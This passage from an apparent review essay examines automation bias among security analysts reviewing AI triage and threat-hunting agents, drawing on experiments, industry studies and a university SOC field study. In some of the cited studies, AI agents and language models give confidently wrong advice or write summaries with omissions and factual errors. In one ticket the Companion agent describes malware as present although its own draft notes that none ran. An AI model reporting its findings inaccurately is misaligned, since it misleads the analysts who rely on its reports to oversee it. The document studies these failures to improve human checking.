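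The first style was a confidence display, such as a bar showing how likely the alert was to be real. The second was a written explanation of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar and let participants click to read the reasoning.

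| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Mental workload, 0–100 | Trust score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written explanation | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Accuracy was 65% with the confidence display and 82% with the hybrid. The hybrid and the counterfactual did not differ significantly in accuracy, but participants found the hybrid less demanding. Rajhans recommends a layered display, which shows a short summary first and lets the analyst open more detail. In the backup case, the first layer might show a 23% chance of theft. The second would show that the machine is not on the server list and that there is no ticket, and the third would show that the estimate would fall if the machine were on the list.

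That third layer could be the most useful because it shows which record to check. But analysts have to choose to open it, and they may see little reason to after reading a confident summary. In the study, 42% of participants said they "glanced but rarely inspected details" when they had only the confidence display. A layered display is therefore risky for refuting evidence unless the first layer at least mentions it briefly.

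The study doesn't show that any of these explanations is better than none, because every participant received an explanation with every alert. Rajhans also doesn't report separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations. If the AI was right about 14 of the 16 alerts, participants who followed it every time would score 88%, higher than the average for any of the four styles. A display that only persuaded people to agree with the AI would then raise their accuracy without helping them catch its errors.

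Rajhans measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system. The questionnaire doesn't compare that trust with how often the system was right, so someone who completely trusted a faulty system would score 100. The hybrid's score of 77.9 therefore means that participants trusted the AI more, possibly too much.

The study also measured how often participants changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. The rate ranged from 12% with the confidence display to 23% with the hybrid. Rajhans describes the hybrid's reversals as "justified", but the study's definition includes every change, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. Rajhans treats the design advice as preliminary because the study had 24 participants, who each saw only four alerts per style.

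The wording of a recommendation may also affect whether people accept it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants, not all of them professional analysts, triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool that gave some misleading advice. They accepted recommendations more readily when the tool used definite language than when it hedged, and some mentioned its tone when they explained their decisions. If the same is true of hunting reports, analysts will accept "the account is compromised" more readily than "the account may be compromised", even when the evidence is identical.

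Malamas and Koutras also report that participants who met misleading advice early stayed sceptical after the tool improved, while others came to accept its advice almost automatically. They say this shows how early errors shape later trust, but they also say that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way for everyone. The early errors therefore can't by themselves explain why only some participants became sceptical. Perhaps only some participants noticed them. Malamas and Koutras don't give the number of participants in their description of the procedure or any effect sizes in their results, so the pattern is best treated as a hypothesis.

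### Faster investigations with no record of the AI's errors

Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) presents a larger and more favourable comparison. The alliance, an industry body, worked with Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates alerts. According to the press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the study randomly assigned 148 people with varying levels of SOC experience to work with Dropzone's agent or without AI. Each person investigated two alerts that initial triage had escalated. One involved unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other involved repeated failed logins to Microsoft accounts.

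The group with the agent finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster. The alliance also says that this group was 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports smaller gains in accuracy. It gives accuracy as 97% with AI and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are relative gains of only about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may measure different things, since the study also scored how complete each investigation was. But Dropzone AI describes the larger figures as the increase in analysts' likelihood of reaching the correct conclusion, and the percentages in Virtualization Review contradict that description.

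To judge automation bias, we need to know whether the agent was ever wrong. The alliance's press release and summary don't report how accurate the agent's conclusions were or mention any planted errors. If the agent was right about both alerts, participants could have scored well by copying its answers. The published percentages don't show whether the 15% who got the second alert wrong despite having access to AI followed an incorrect conclusion or rejected a correct one.

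The alliance describes the alerts as cases in which people have to "validate a malicious finding". If both alerts were real attacks, the test also could not show whether analysts would reject a false alarm. A better test would include some alerts that the agent had wrongly judged malicious and some it had wrongly judged harmless, and would report the results for those separately, as Bono did.

Participants in both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review interprets this as a sign that the improvement came from efficiency and not over-reliance. But people can rely too much on a tool without feeling more confident than those who work alone. Their confidence would be most worrying if it stayed at 3.7 when the agent was wrong, and the study gives no figures for those cases.

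The study has better evidence about thoroughness. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, researchers scored each investigation on seven criteria taken from experts' model answers. The average score fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the group without AI, but by 16% in the group with it. The alliance attributes the fall to fatigue, but two investigations are a short test of fatigue, and the second alert may have been harder to document. The smaller fall in the AI group could still be a real benefit, although an analyst who copied a complete-looking report from the agent would also score well on these criteria.

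Dropzone supported the project and is a corporate member of the alliance, which says the company had no influence on the research. The results are good evidence that a first-time user can finish these two kinds of investigation faster with the agent, but they don't help to estimate how many of the agent's errors an analyst would catch.

### Wrong advice on harder tasks

Some smaller studies looked at people using general-purpose language models for security questions. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) gave the same tasks to two groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity. Eleven worked alone, and ten could use any language model they liked.

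The group with models generally did better on easy and medium tasks. For example, 88% correctly recognised one legitimate email, compared with 18% of the group without models. The results on hard tasks were mixed. When matching defences to kinds of attack, students with models more often chose automated response for floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. But they often recommended redundancy (keeping spare systems) against attacks that exploit unknown software flaws, and a spare system with the same flaw offers little protection. Several also chose the wrong defence on another hard question.

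Pekaric and colleagues think that students accepted answers that sounded confident but were wrong. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the students' answers. The students chose their own models and didn't always use them, and the researchers planted no errors, so some of the wrong answers could have come from the students themselves. The groups had 10 and 11 people, so a few weaker students could also have produced the differences between them.

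*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it compares non-experts' answers on phishing and intrusion detection before and after they consulted a model. Some participants gave up a correct answer when the model confidently told them something else. Others ignored correct advice because it sounded uncertain or unclear. An agent therefore needs to hedge more strongly when it is more likely to be wrong. Asking it to hedge every finding might only replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

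Even experts can be misled by a model. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a study of reverse engineering, in which people work out what a program does without its source code. When a model confidently suggested a flaw that did not exist, the experts frequently followed the lead. Reverse engineering resembles hunting more closely than email triage does, because the person has to decide where to look next. A false lead can therefore take time away from finding the real flaw, even if the expert eventually rejects it.

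### Errors in incident summaries

An analyst can also receive a misleading account of an investigation that reached the right conclusion. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied the summaries that security teams write for managers, auditors and lawyers at the end of an investigation. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, ran experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents.

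When language models wrote the summaries alone, they left out critical details in 35% of cases and added factual errors in 42%. Some summaries may have had both problems, so between 42% and 77% had at least one. When analysts worked with the models, writing took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. These results come from models available by August 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

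As with hunting findings, omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. Someone who investigated the incident would probably remember a compromised account that the summary left out. A person who only receives a hunting agent's report would not, so the benefits of writing summaries together may be smaller when the agent has also done the investigation. An agent could make omissions easier to catch by listing, next to the summary, every account and machine it examined, so a reviewer can see which ones the summary doesn't mention.

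### From triage to hunting

None of these experiments asked people to review a hunting agent's search through an organisation's telemetry. The phishing trial comes closest, but reviewing a hunt differs from reviewing an email in ways that affect how much of the result carries over.

In the phishing trial, analysts accepted nearly half of the agent's wrong benign verdicts, even though their folders held everything they needed to judge each email, including the suspicious link. When a hunt misses an intruder, the evidence is still somewhere in the logs, as in the benchmark by Chona and colleagues, but analysts have to find it themselves. They will probably accept more wrong verdicts in that case, though this is an inference and nobody has measured the rate.

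Bono's planted errors also cover only one way a hunting agent can fail, which is to reach the wrong verdict on emails that are genuine and available. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether analysts would notice an invented record, a misread log or a query that excluded the right machine. Analysts may be better at catching some of these, such as invented records.

Hunters also work under different conditions from Bono's analysts, who spent about two minutes on each email, if his times are in minutes, and earned more for working fast. A hunter who receives one report a day might spend an hour on it, rerun the queries and ask a colleague. Hunters also tend to be more senior, but Bono's results give little reason to expect experience alone to help. Analysts with less than a year of experience had recall eight or nine percentage points higher than the others. He attributes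 this to junior analysts doing more phishing triage day to day. Practice at the specific task may matter more than seniority, and few analysts have much practice reviewing hunting agents.

The figures for auto-closing apply least well to threat hunting, because intrusions are much rarer than phishing emails. In the earlier example of 10,000 machine-days, the agent leaves 9,891 unflagged, one of which is compromised. If analysts reviewed all 9,891 with the Aware group's error rates, they would have a 54% chance of catching the intrusion and would raise about 1,385 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, the reviews alone would take about 3,300 hours. A team that uses a hunting agent therefore has to leave nearly all of the agent's negative results unread, whatever the team decides about auto-closing phishing emails.

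The tendency to agree with a benign verdict is more likely to carry over to practice than any of the percentages. Analysts showed it even though they knew how often the agent was wrong, had the evidence available and earned four times as many points for a malicious email as for a harmless one. Field studies such as *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) observe how analysts use AI assistants in a working SOC, where all of those conditions may be absent.

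## Experiments in other fields on getting people to check

Analysts in the phishing trial accepted wrong verdicts even when they had the evidence in front of them. Researchers in other fields have looked for ways to get people to use such evidence, either by making it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking or by making the answer easier to check. They mostly recruited people online for the early experiments, but more recently they have tested pathologists, experienced quiz players and army cadets.

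### Slowing people down

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason about the case. Doctors use simple versions, such as a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, note that in clinical studies such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. They designed three forcing functions for people working with an AI and tested them on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

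Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. One group worked without it. Two groups saw its suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence figure whenever it was low. The other three groups each had a different forced step: clicking a button to see the suggestion, choosing an answer before seeing it, or waiting 30 seconds for it to appear.

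The forced steps significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The steps mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A SOC that adds such a step should expect complaints, and some analysts may gain little from it.

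*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that the forced steps also made people follow correct suggestions less often. Whether the steps help overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 verdicts, and a forced step leads analysts to reject an extra 20% of the wrong ones and an extra 5% of the right ones. If 50 verdicts are wrong, analysts correct 10 more errors and overrule about 48 more correct verdicts. If 500 are wrong, they correct 100 more errors and overrule only 25 more correct verdicts. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests using forced steps for the kinds of finding that the agent often gets wrong.

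The total delay depends on the length of the queue. A 30-second wait would add more than seven hours to reviewing the 880 emails in the earlier example, but hardly matters to a hunter who reads one report a day. A wait can help only if people spend it looking at the evidence, so the interface would have to display the records before the verdict.

Asking people to consider a rival explanation has less experimental support than the literature sometimes implies. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, says earlier research showed that people rely on an AI less when they have to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. This appears to refer to the meal experiment, which did not include a condition that required this. The idea is still reasonable, since doctors already use it and it fits Rudolph's results with trainee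 anaesthetists.

### Making the check easier

Buçinca and colleagues think that people form a general view of how competent the AI is and rarely evaluate each explanation, so an explanation can raise that view just by being there. A hunting report with six log excerpts and a list of attacker techniques looks like competent work whether or not the excerpts support the verdict.

Vasconcelos and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it. This applies the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile to the reviewer's own time and rewards. Many experiments had used explanations that took about as much work to check as doing the task itself. For example, reading an AI's explanation of a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so people have little reason to use the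 explanation to check the answer rather than rely on it.

They tested this in five experiments, in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. Easier-to-follow explanations and larger payments for correct answers reduced over-reliance further. In the final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

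The experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which extra work discouraged corrections, fits this account. The same reasoning should apply to hunters, because it depends on effort and reward, not on mazes. Hunting findings could even benefit more than most, because repeating a hunt takes hours, while opening a link to the change ticket takes seconds. The payment result also matters, because a SOC that rewards analysts only for closing cases quickly gives them a reason not to open the link.

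A person solving a maze, however, can see all of it. An analyst who follows every link in a finding still sees only the records that the agent retrieved, so easier checks will mostly expose misread records and overlooked explanations.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) later tried one of Buçinca and colleagues' forced steps, making people commit to an answer first, in a more realistic setting. The study ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players, who worked in teams with AI agents they picked from a pool of 16. On the questions relevant here, each team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

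The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An agent's answer picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. When teams started out right, they switched to an agent's wrong answer 1.7% of the time. They missed a correct answer from an agent in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped.

These error rates are very low, but every team answered first, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much that step contributed. The players were also skilled and keen to win, and they could see during play which agents had been right. When the two agents disagreed, the teams' ability to pick the correct one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Hunters seldom get such quick feedback, because a missed intruder may stay hidden for months.

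Answering first also helps only people who have an answer. In about half the cases, the team had no answer or no confidence in it, and it then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so the team adopted a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The 1.7% doesn't include those errors, because the team had no correct answer to give up. An analyst who opens a hunting report without having looked at any telemetry also has no answer of their own.

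People can also find it hard to abandon an early answer. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to switch in 64.5% of cases. In the backup case, an analyst who had already written "migration" might take one agent's agreement as confirmation and ignore another that had found the stolen password.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites several studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately if they formed a hypothesis before seeing its recommendation. An analyst could do this by examining the login and the archive and writing down an explanation before reading the agent's verdict. But the agent would usually have selected those records, so the analyst's first opinion would still depend on the agent's search, though not on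 its verdict.

The tournaments also give some evidence about which explanations people believe. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the agents' explanations. The understanding of the question shown in an explanation, as graded by a language model, predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right. More superficial features, such as quotations, predicted with 70% accuracy which explanation players chose. Tying the answer to specific evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. These are correlations, and clearer explanations may have come with easier questions. They still give a reason to be careful with quoted log lines, which can make a finding more persuasive even when harmless activity would produce the same lines.

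### How often people give up a correct judgement

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias among 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a common genetic test.

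In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right without it switched to a wrong judgement that matched the AI's wrong estimate. In another 29, the AI led an expert from a wrong judgement to a right one. The AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The average error can fall even though more judgements became wrong than right, because experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. Someone who estimated 20% alone and then saw 40% might settle on 30%, which crosses the threshold. If the true figure is 24%, the final estimate is only slightly worse, but the judgement has gone from right to wrong.

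Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give a slightly different estimate the second time and no group repeated the task without the AI's help. There were 19 reversals with the time limit and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues say time pressure made the reversals more severe, because the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. With so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily produce that difference. The evidence that experts moved closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure is stronger, because it uses nearly all the judgements.

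In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the nine-country survey behind *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether it was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. On easy trials with wrong AI advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both estimates are statistically adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

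The pathologists' 7% and the cadets' 8.3% look similar, but the researchers divided by different things.

| Study | Error counted | Cases it is divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct judgement reversed in line with a wrong AI estimate | All 560 judgements with AI, whether it was right or wrong | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues, raw counts | Switch to the AI's wrong answer | All easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% of cadets' trials, 9.0% of the public's |
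| Kahn and colleagues, model estimates | Switch to the AI's wrong answer | Easy trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% for cadets, 18.2% for the public |
| Gor and colleagues | Correct answer given up for a wrong AI answer | All cases where the team's first answer was right | 1.7% |

About half the advice given to the cadets was wrong, so their rate roughly doubles when only the wrong advice is counted. The pathologists' rate would also rise if it covered only the cases in which an expert had been right and the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of the 560 judgements, and the experts had been right in 100 of those when working alone. The 38 reversals would then be 38% of those 100 judgements. The 46% in the phishing trial is closest to this kind of figure, because it covers only emails wrongly given a benign verdict.

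Even the 8.3% includes some trials in which the error was impossible, because a cadet whose first answer was wrong could not switch to that same answer. In the practice round, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, while guessing would give 50%. If they did as well on the easy trials, the error rates among people whose first answer was correct would be about 11% for cadets and 35% for the public.

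Someone who is almost guessing also has a good reason to take advice, so part of the public's 35% may reflect sensible uncertainty. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but five practice questions are only a rough measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped them, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

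Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of easy trials. That figure probably doesn't measure distrust because, judging by the total number of trials, it seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch. A SOC that wants to measure under-reliance should count only the cases in which the agent was right and the analyst initially disagreed.

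### Experts and online participants

Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed published studies of AI that explains its recommendations to see whether automation bias came mainly from bored online workers, which would give security teams less to worry about. They list nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on unfamiliar tasks. Three used experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also gave experts familiar tasks.

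The categories add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the counts are approximate. The tasks also differed. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, which is hard to check, while experts more often judged something already in front of them. Ziadeh and Knoche therefore only suggest, as an explanation, that online workers had little incentive to review the advice.

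Judging by later results, expertise probably reduces the bias without removing it. Among the pathologists, those with more experience relied on the AI less, although only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience. But the experts still reversed correct judgements, and security analysts who were doing a familiar task and were paid for performance missed 46% of the planted malicious emails.

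Asking analysts how sure they are will not reliably identify the verdicts that need a second look. The pathologists felt more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more when they were more confident in the assisted judgement.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested it with simulated office email in *Hacking the Human*. Each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Each participant in that group saw only three attacks, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Sawyer and Hancock note that as filters remove more attacks, people become worse at catching those that get through.

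Part of the effect may be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a reader scores each email by how suspicious it seems. The scores of harmless and malicious emails follow bell curves of equal width, with the malicious average two standard deviations higher. Suppose also that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. When 20% of emails are attacks, a reader using the best threshold misses 7% of the attacks and flags 29% of the harmless emails. When 1% are attacks, the best threshold is much higher, and the reader misses 56% of the attacks and flags fewer than 2% of the harmless emails.

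The reader is equally good at telling the emails apart in both cases, so asking for more concentration is unlikely to help much. If better evidence moves the averages three standard deviations apart, the best threshold at 1% prevalence misses only 23% of the attacks and produces slightly fewer false alarms. The prevalence effect is therefore another reason to show analysts the records that separate an attack from its innocent explanation. This calculation leaves out the possibility that people may also stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything.

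A hunting agent changes how rare intrusions are in the material a reviewer checks. In the earlier machine-days example, real intrusions were far more common among the agent's findings than in the telemetry as a whole, so the prevalence effect should be weaker for people reviewing the findings than for people reading raw telemetry. Intrusions were rarest among the unflagged machine-days, so the effect should be strongest there.

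For a reviewer checking an agent's work, the agent's mistakes are the rare target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a better model cuts an agent's error rate from 10% to 2%, but reviewers who used to catch 60% of the errors now catch 30%. Uncaught errors still fall from 4% of findings to 1.4%, so the upgrade is worthwhile, but a team that assumed reviewers would keep catching 60% would expect 0.8%.

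Having the agent stay silent when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction, may make missed targets more common. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that the method reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. One possible reason is that people take silence as reassurance. A hunting agent that can't decide about a machine should therefore report it as uncertain, so that the analyst doesn't mistake it for one the agent has cleared. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a related problem, in which tired reviewers may look only at the parts of an image or document that an AI has highlighted.

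### Adapting the designs to a hunt

Each kind of forced step could fit into the review of the backup case, where the agent has to decide whether the activity is a theft or a migration.

| What the analyst does | In the backup case | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judges first | Reads the login, the archive record and the server list, writes down the likelier explanation, then opens the verdict | The agent selected the records |
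| Requests the verdict | Clicks a button to see it | Clicking may become a habit |
| Waits | Sees the records for 30 seconds before the verdict appears | The analyst may spend the time on something else |
| Answers a question about the evidence | Names the machine that logged in and checks whether it is on the server list | A correct answer may not lead to any thought about the verdict |
| Considers a rival explanation | States what a migration would leave in the logs, then looks for it | The analyst may choose a weak rival that is easy to dismiss |

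Having analysts record their own judgment before they see the verdict is the most promising method to test, because the trivia players accepted judging first and it leaves a record of what the analyst thought. A question about the evidence is also worth testing if the analyst can get it wrong. For example, an analyst has to open the login record to name the machine, but can tick a box marked "evidence reviewed" without opening anything. The button and the wait are easier to build, but neither requires the analyst to look at a record.

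None of these steps directly addresses an event that the agent never retrieved. In the experiments on meals, tissue and aircraft, people had the relevant material in front of them. A hunter would need a different prompt, such as a request to name one log that should contain traces of a theft and check whether the agent searched it. An experiment in a SOC would have to test whether this uncovers missed activity or only makes the form longer.

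That experiment would have to be larger than most in this field. If each analyst saw one planted error, a trial would need about 140 analysts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 46% to 30%. The phishing trial had between 52 and 59 people per group. Giving each analyst several planted errors would reduce the number of people needed, but it would make errors more common than they are in real work. Analysts who meet more errors are likely to look harder for them.

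## What analysts do and say when they work with AI

Bono's phishing trial gave analysts several advantages they would rarely have on an ordinary shift. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* studies analysts doing real work. Two doctoral students spent 14 months as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC, built an AI agent for the job they were learning, and then gave it to their colleagues.

### An agent built inside a university SOC

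Most of the staff were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. In a typical ticket, a machine on the network had contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst checked the address's reputation with outside services, searched the logs for the internal machine, and used two more systems to trace that machine to its owner. Each lookup depended on the one before it. According to the researchers, analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it deciding whether an alert was real.

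The agent, called the Companion, does the lookups and drafts the report that closes the ticket. Its work is triage rather than hunting because every job starts from an alert. The model runs on a machine inside the SOC and can call only a fixed set of read-only tools, so a mistaken investigation wastes time but the agent can't disable an account or change a log.

The interface shows each query and its raw result as the investigation runs, and keeps both afterwards. Google's agent is the only commercial system described earlier that is known to give analysts a comparable record. Analysts can ask the Companion follow-up questions, supply facts it lacks, or start a separate conversation to explore another reading of the evidence. They can also edit its instructions, which set the order of lookups, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report.

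The researchers used the Companion themselves first and offered it to other analysts, who could choose whether to use it, for the last four months. Managers chose analysts with at least six months' experience because they would be less likely to miss its mistakes. The researchers compared the Companion's draft with the report the analyst filed for 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. The tickets came from six analysts, and three of them supplied 100 of the 108.

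### From text to screenshots

At first the Companion described the results of its lookups in words. The descriptions were correct, but analysts wouldn't accept them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks.

Analysts always attached screenshots of their sources to their own reports, so the researchers changed the tools to capture an image of the matching web page with each lookup. Because the model could produce only text, it could falsely claim that a reputation service had flagged an address, but it couldn't fake the screenshot of the service's page.

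The first ticket with screenshots dates from 28 May. The Companion's share of the SOC's tickets later rose from near zero to 47.9% over the last four weeks of measurement, peaking at 65.4% in week 15. The researchers call the screenshots the largest turning point in adoption and conclude that analysts will use an agent if they can quickly verify its output.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the rise suggests. The median share of a draft kept in the final report rose from 50.0% before the screenshots to 96.7% after them, but there were only three earlier tickets, so the first median is the score of a single ticket. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive. They also introduced a new default report layout in mid-July, near the start of those last four weeks. Some analysts left during the period, another joined, and those who stayed had time to get used to the tool.

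The screenshots also saved work for analysts who had to attach a picture of each page. A text report had helped them little because they still had to open every page. Once the draft included the pictures, it was nearly ready to file, so more analysts might have used the Companion even if the screenshots hadn't increased their confidence in it.

A captured page shows that a source exists, but not that it is relevant to the alert. In one ticket, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that tells a computer its own public address. The alert linked, only as background, to a sample of malware known to use such services. The Companion looked up the sample and wrote as though it were on the machine, even though it noted in the same draft that no matching program had run there. An image of the malware's page would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the malware was on the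 machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

At least once, though, an analyst used a screenshot to spot a search that was too narrow. The Companion had found nothing in Microsoft's Defender logs, and the analyst told it that the result was empty because the query covered only one type of log. A written statement that the search found nothing would have hidden this mistake. The screenshot showed the query as well as the result, so designers who copy the idea should capture both.

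### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 of the 108 tickets, or 91%. They rarely edited it closely, and mostly either took the draft or wrote their own. They kept at least 95% of the draft on 59 tickets and less than 75% on 28. The low percentages overstate reuse, because even a report written from scratch scores about 50% by mentioning the same machines and addresses.

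How much of a draft analysts kept depended partly on its format. The median share kept was 69.8% under the original instructions and 94.2% under the researchers' revised version, which changed the layout but not the reasoning or the tools. When analysts had written the instructions themselves, the median was 98.2%. The researchers think that analysts grew more comfortable trusting the Companion as they shaped it. They may be right, but analysts would also reuse more of a draft that looked like their own reports, whatever they thought of its accuracy.

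Analysts were less ready to adopt the Companion's judgement. They kept its verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommended action on 69%. The second figure is inflated by 38 tickets that the Companion called benign and for which it recommended doing nothing. Analysts deleted the recommendation on 34 of the other 70 tickets, but usually filed the rest of the draft almost unchanged.

Combining the published counts shows which way analysts moved the verdicts.

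| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst chose a less severe verdict | Analyst kept the verdict | Analyst chose a more severe verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | Not possible | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 8 | 22 | Not possible |
| Total | 108 | 34 | 72 | 2 |

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 34 became less severe, and nobody overturned a benign one. The analysts may have been right every time, since most alerts in a SOC are benign. But nearly all the evidence that they thought for themselves comes from tickets where they dismissed a concern the Companion had raised. In the phishing trial, analysts also tended to defer to benign verdicts. If one of the 38 tickets marked benign had involved a real intruder, the analyst would have filed the draft unchanged, and the study's records would look the same.

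The analysts and the Companion also agreed about the facts more often than the 67% indicates. In four of the seven tickets that the Companion called malicious and the analysts called benign, the firewall had already blocked the incoming traffic because it matched a known attack. The analysts apparently called it benign because it had been stopped and there was nothing left to do. Before a team measures its agent's accuracy, it has to decide whether "benign" means that there was no attack or that no action is needed.

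On 26 tickets, about a quarter of the total, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Fifteen of these came from one detection rule, which fires when a machine uses a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets people outside a network reach a machine inside it. Attackers use these tunnels to control compromised machines, but students also use them to reach their own projects, and analysts at a university know that this is common. The researchers therefore attribute the Companion's uncertainty to a missing base rate (how often such tunnels are harmless at a university) rather than to faulty reasoning.

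That is a fair explanation of why the analysts were usually right, but a base rate can't show that a particular ticket is benign. If one tunnel in 50 belonged to an attacker (an invented figure), the chance that 15 tickets included at least one attacker's tunnel would be about 26%. Deleting the doubt also means that a colleague who later investigates the same machine would find a plain benign verdict, with no sign that the agent had been unsure or that the analyst had relied on what students usually do. Analysts could keep that information by adding a sentence such as "closed because students often run tunnels; owner not contacted".

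### Whether the analysts were checking

The researchers say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts were suspicious of the reports until they could see the sources, changed verdicts they disagreed with, and caught several mistakes. They added at least one screenshot of their own on 51 tickets, which is probably the best sign of independent work in the study, because an analyst has to look something up to take a screenshot of it. On 12 tickets, they filled in a device, a user or other details that the Companion's tools had failed to find.

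The analysts seldom questioned the Companion directly. On 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent no further message after the opening request. On the other 17, they most often wrote to demand raw evidence or to ask for a different format. Analysts who sent no further message may still have read all the queries and results, which the interface had already displayed. The researchers counted messages and edits, which can't show whether anyone opened a query or compared a screenshot with the claim beside it.

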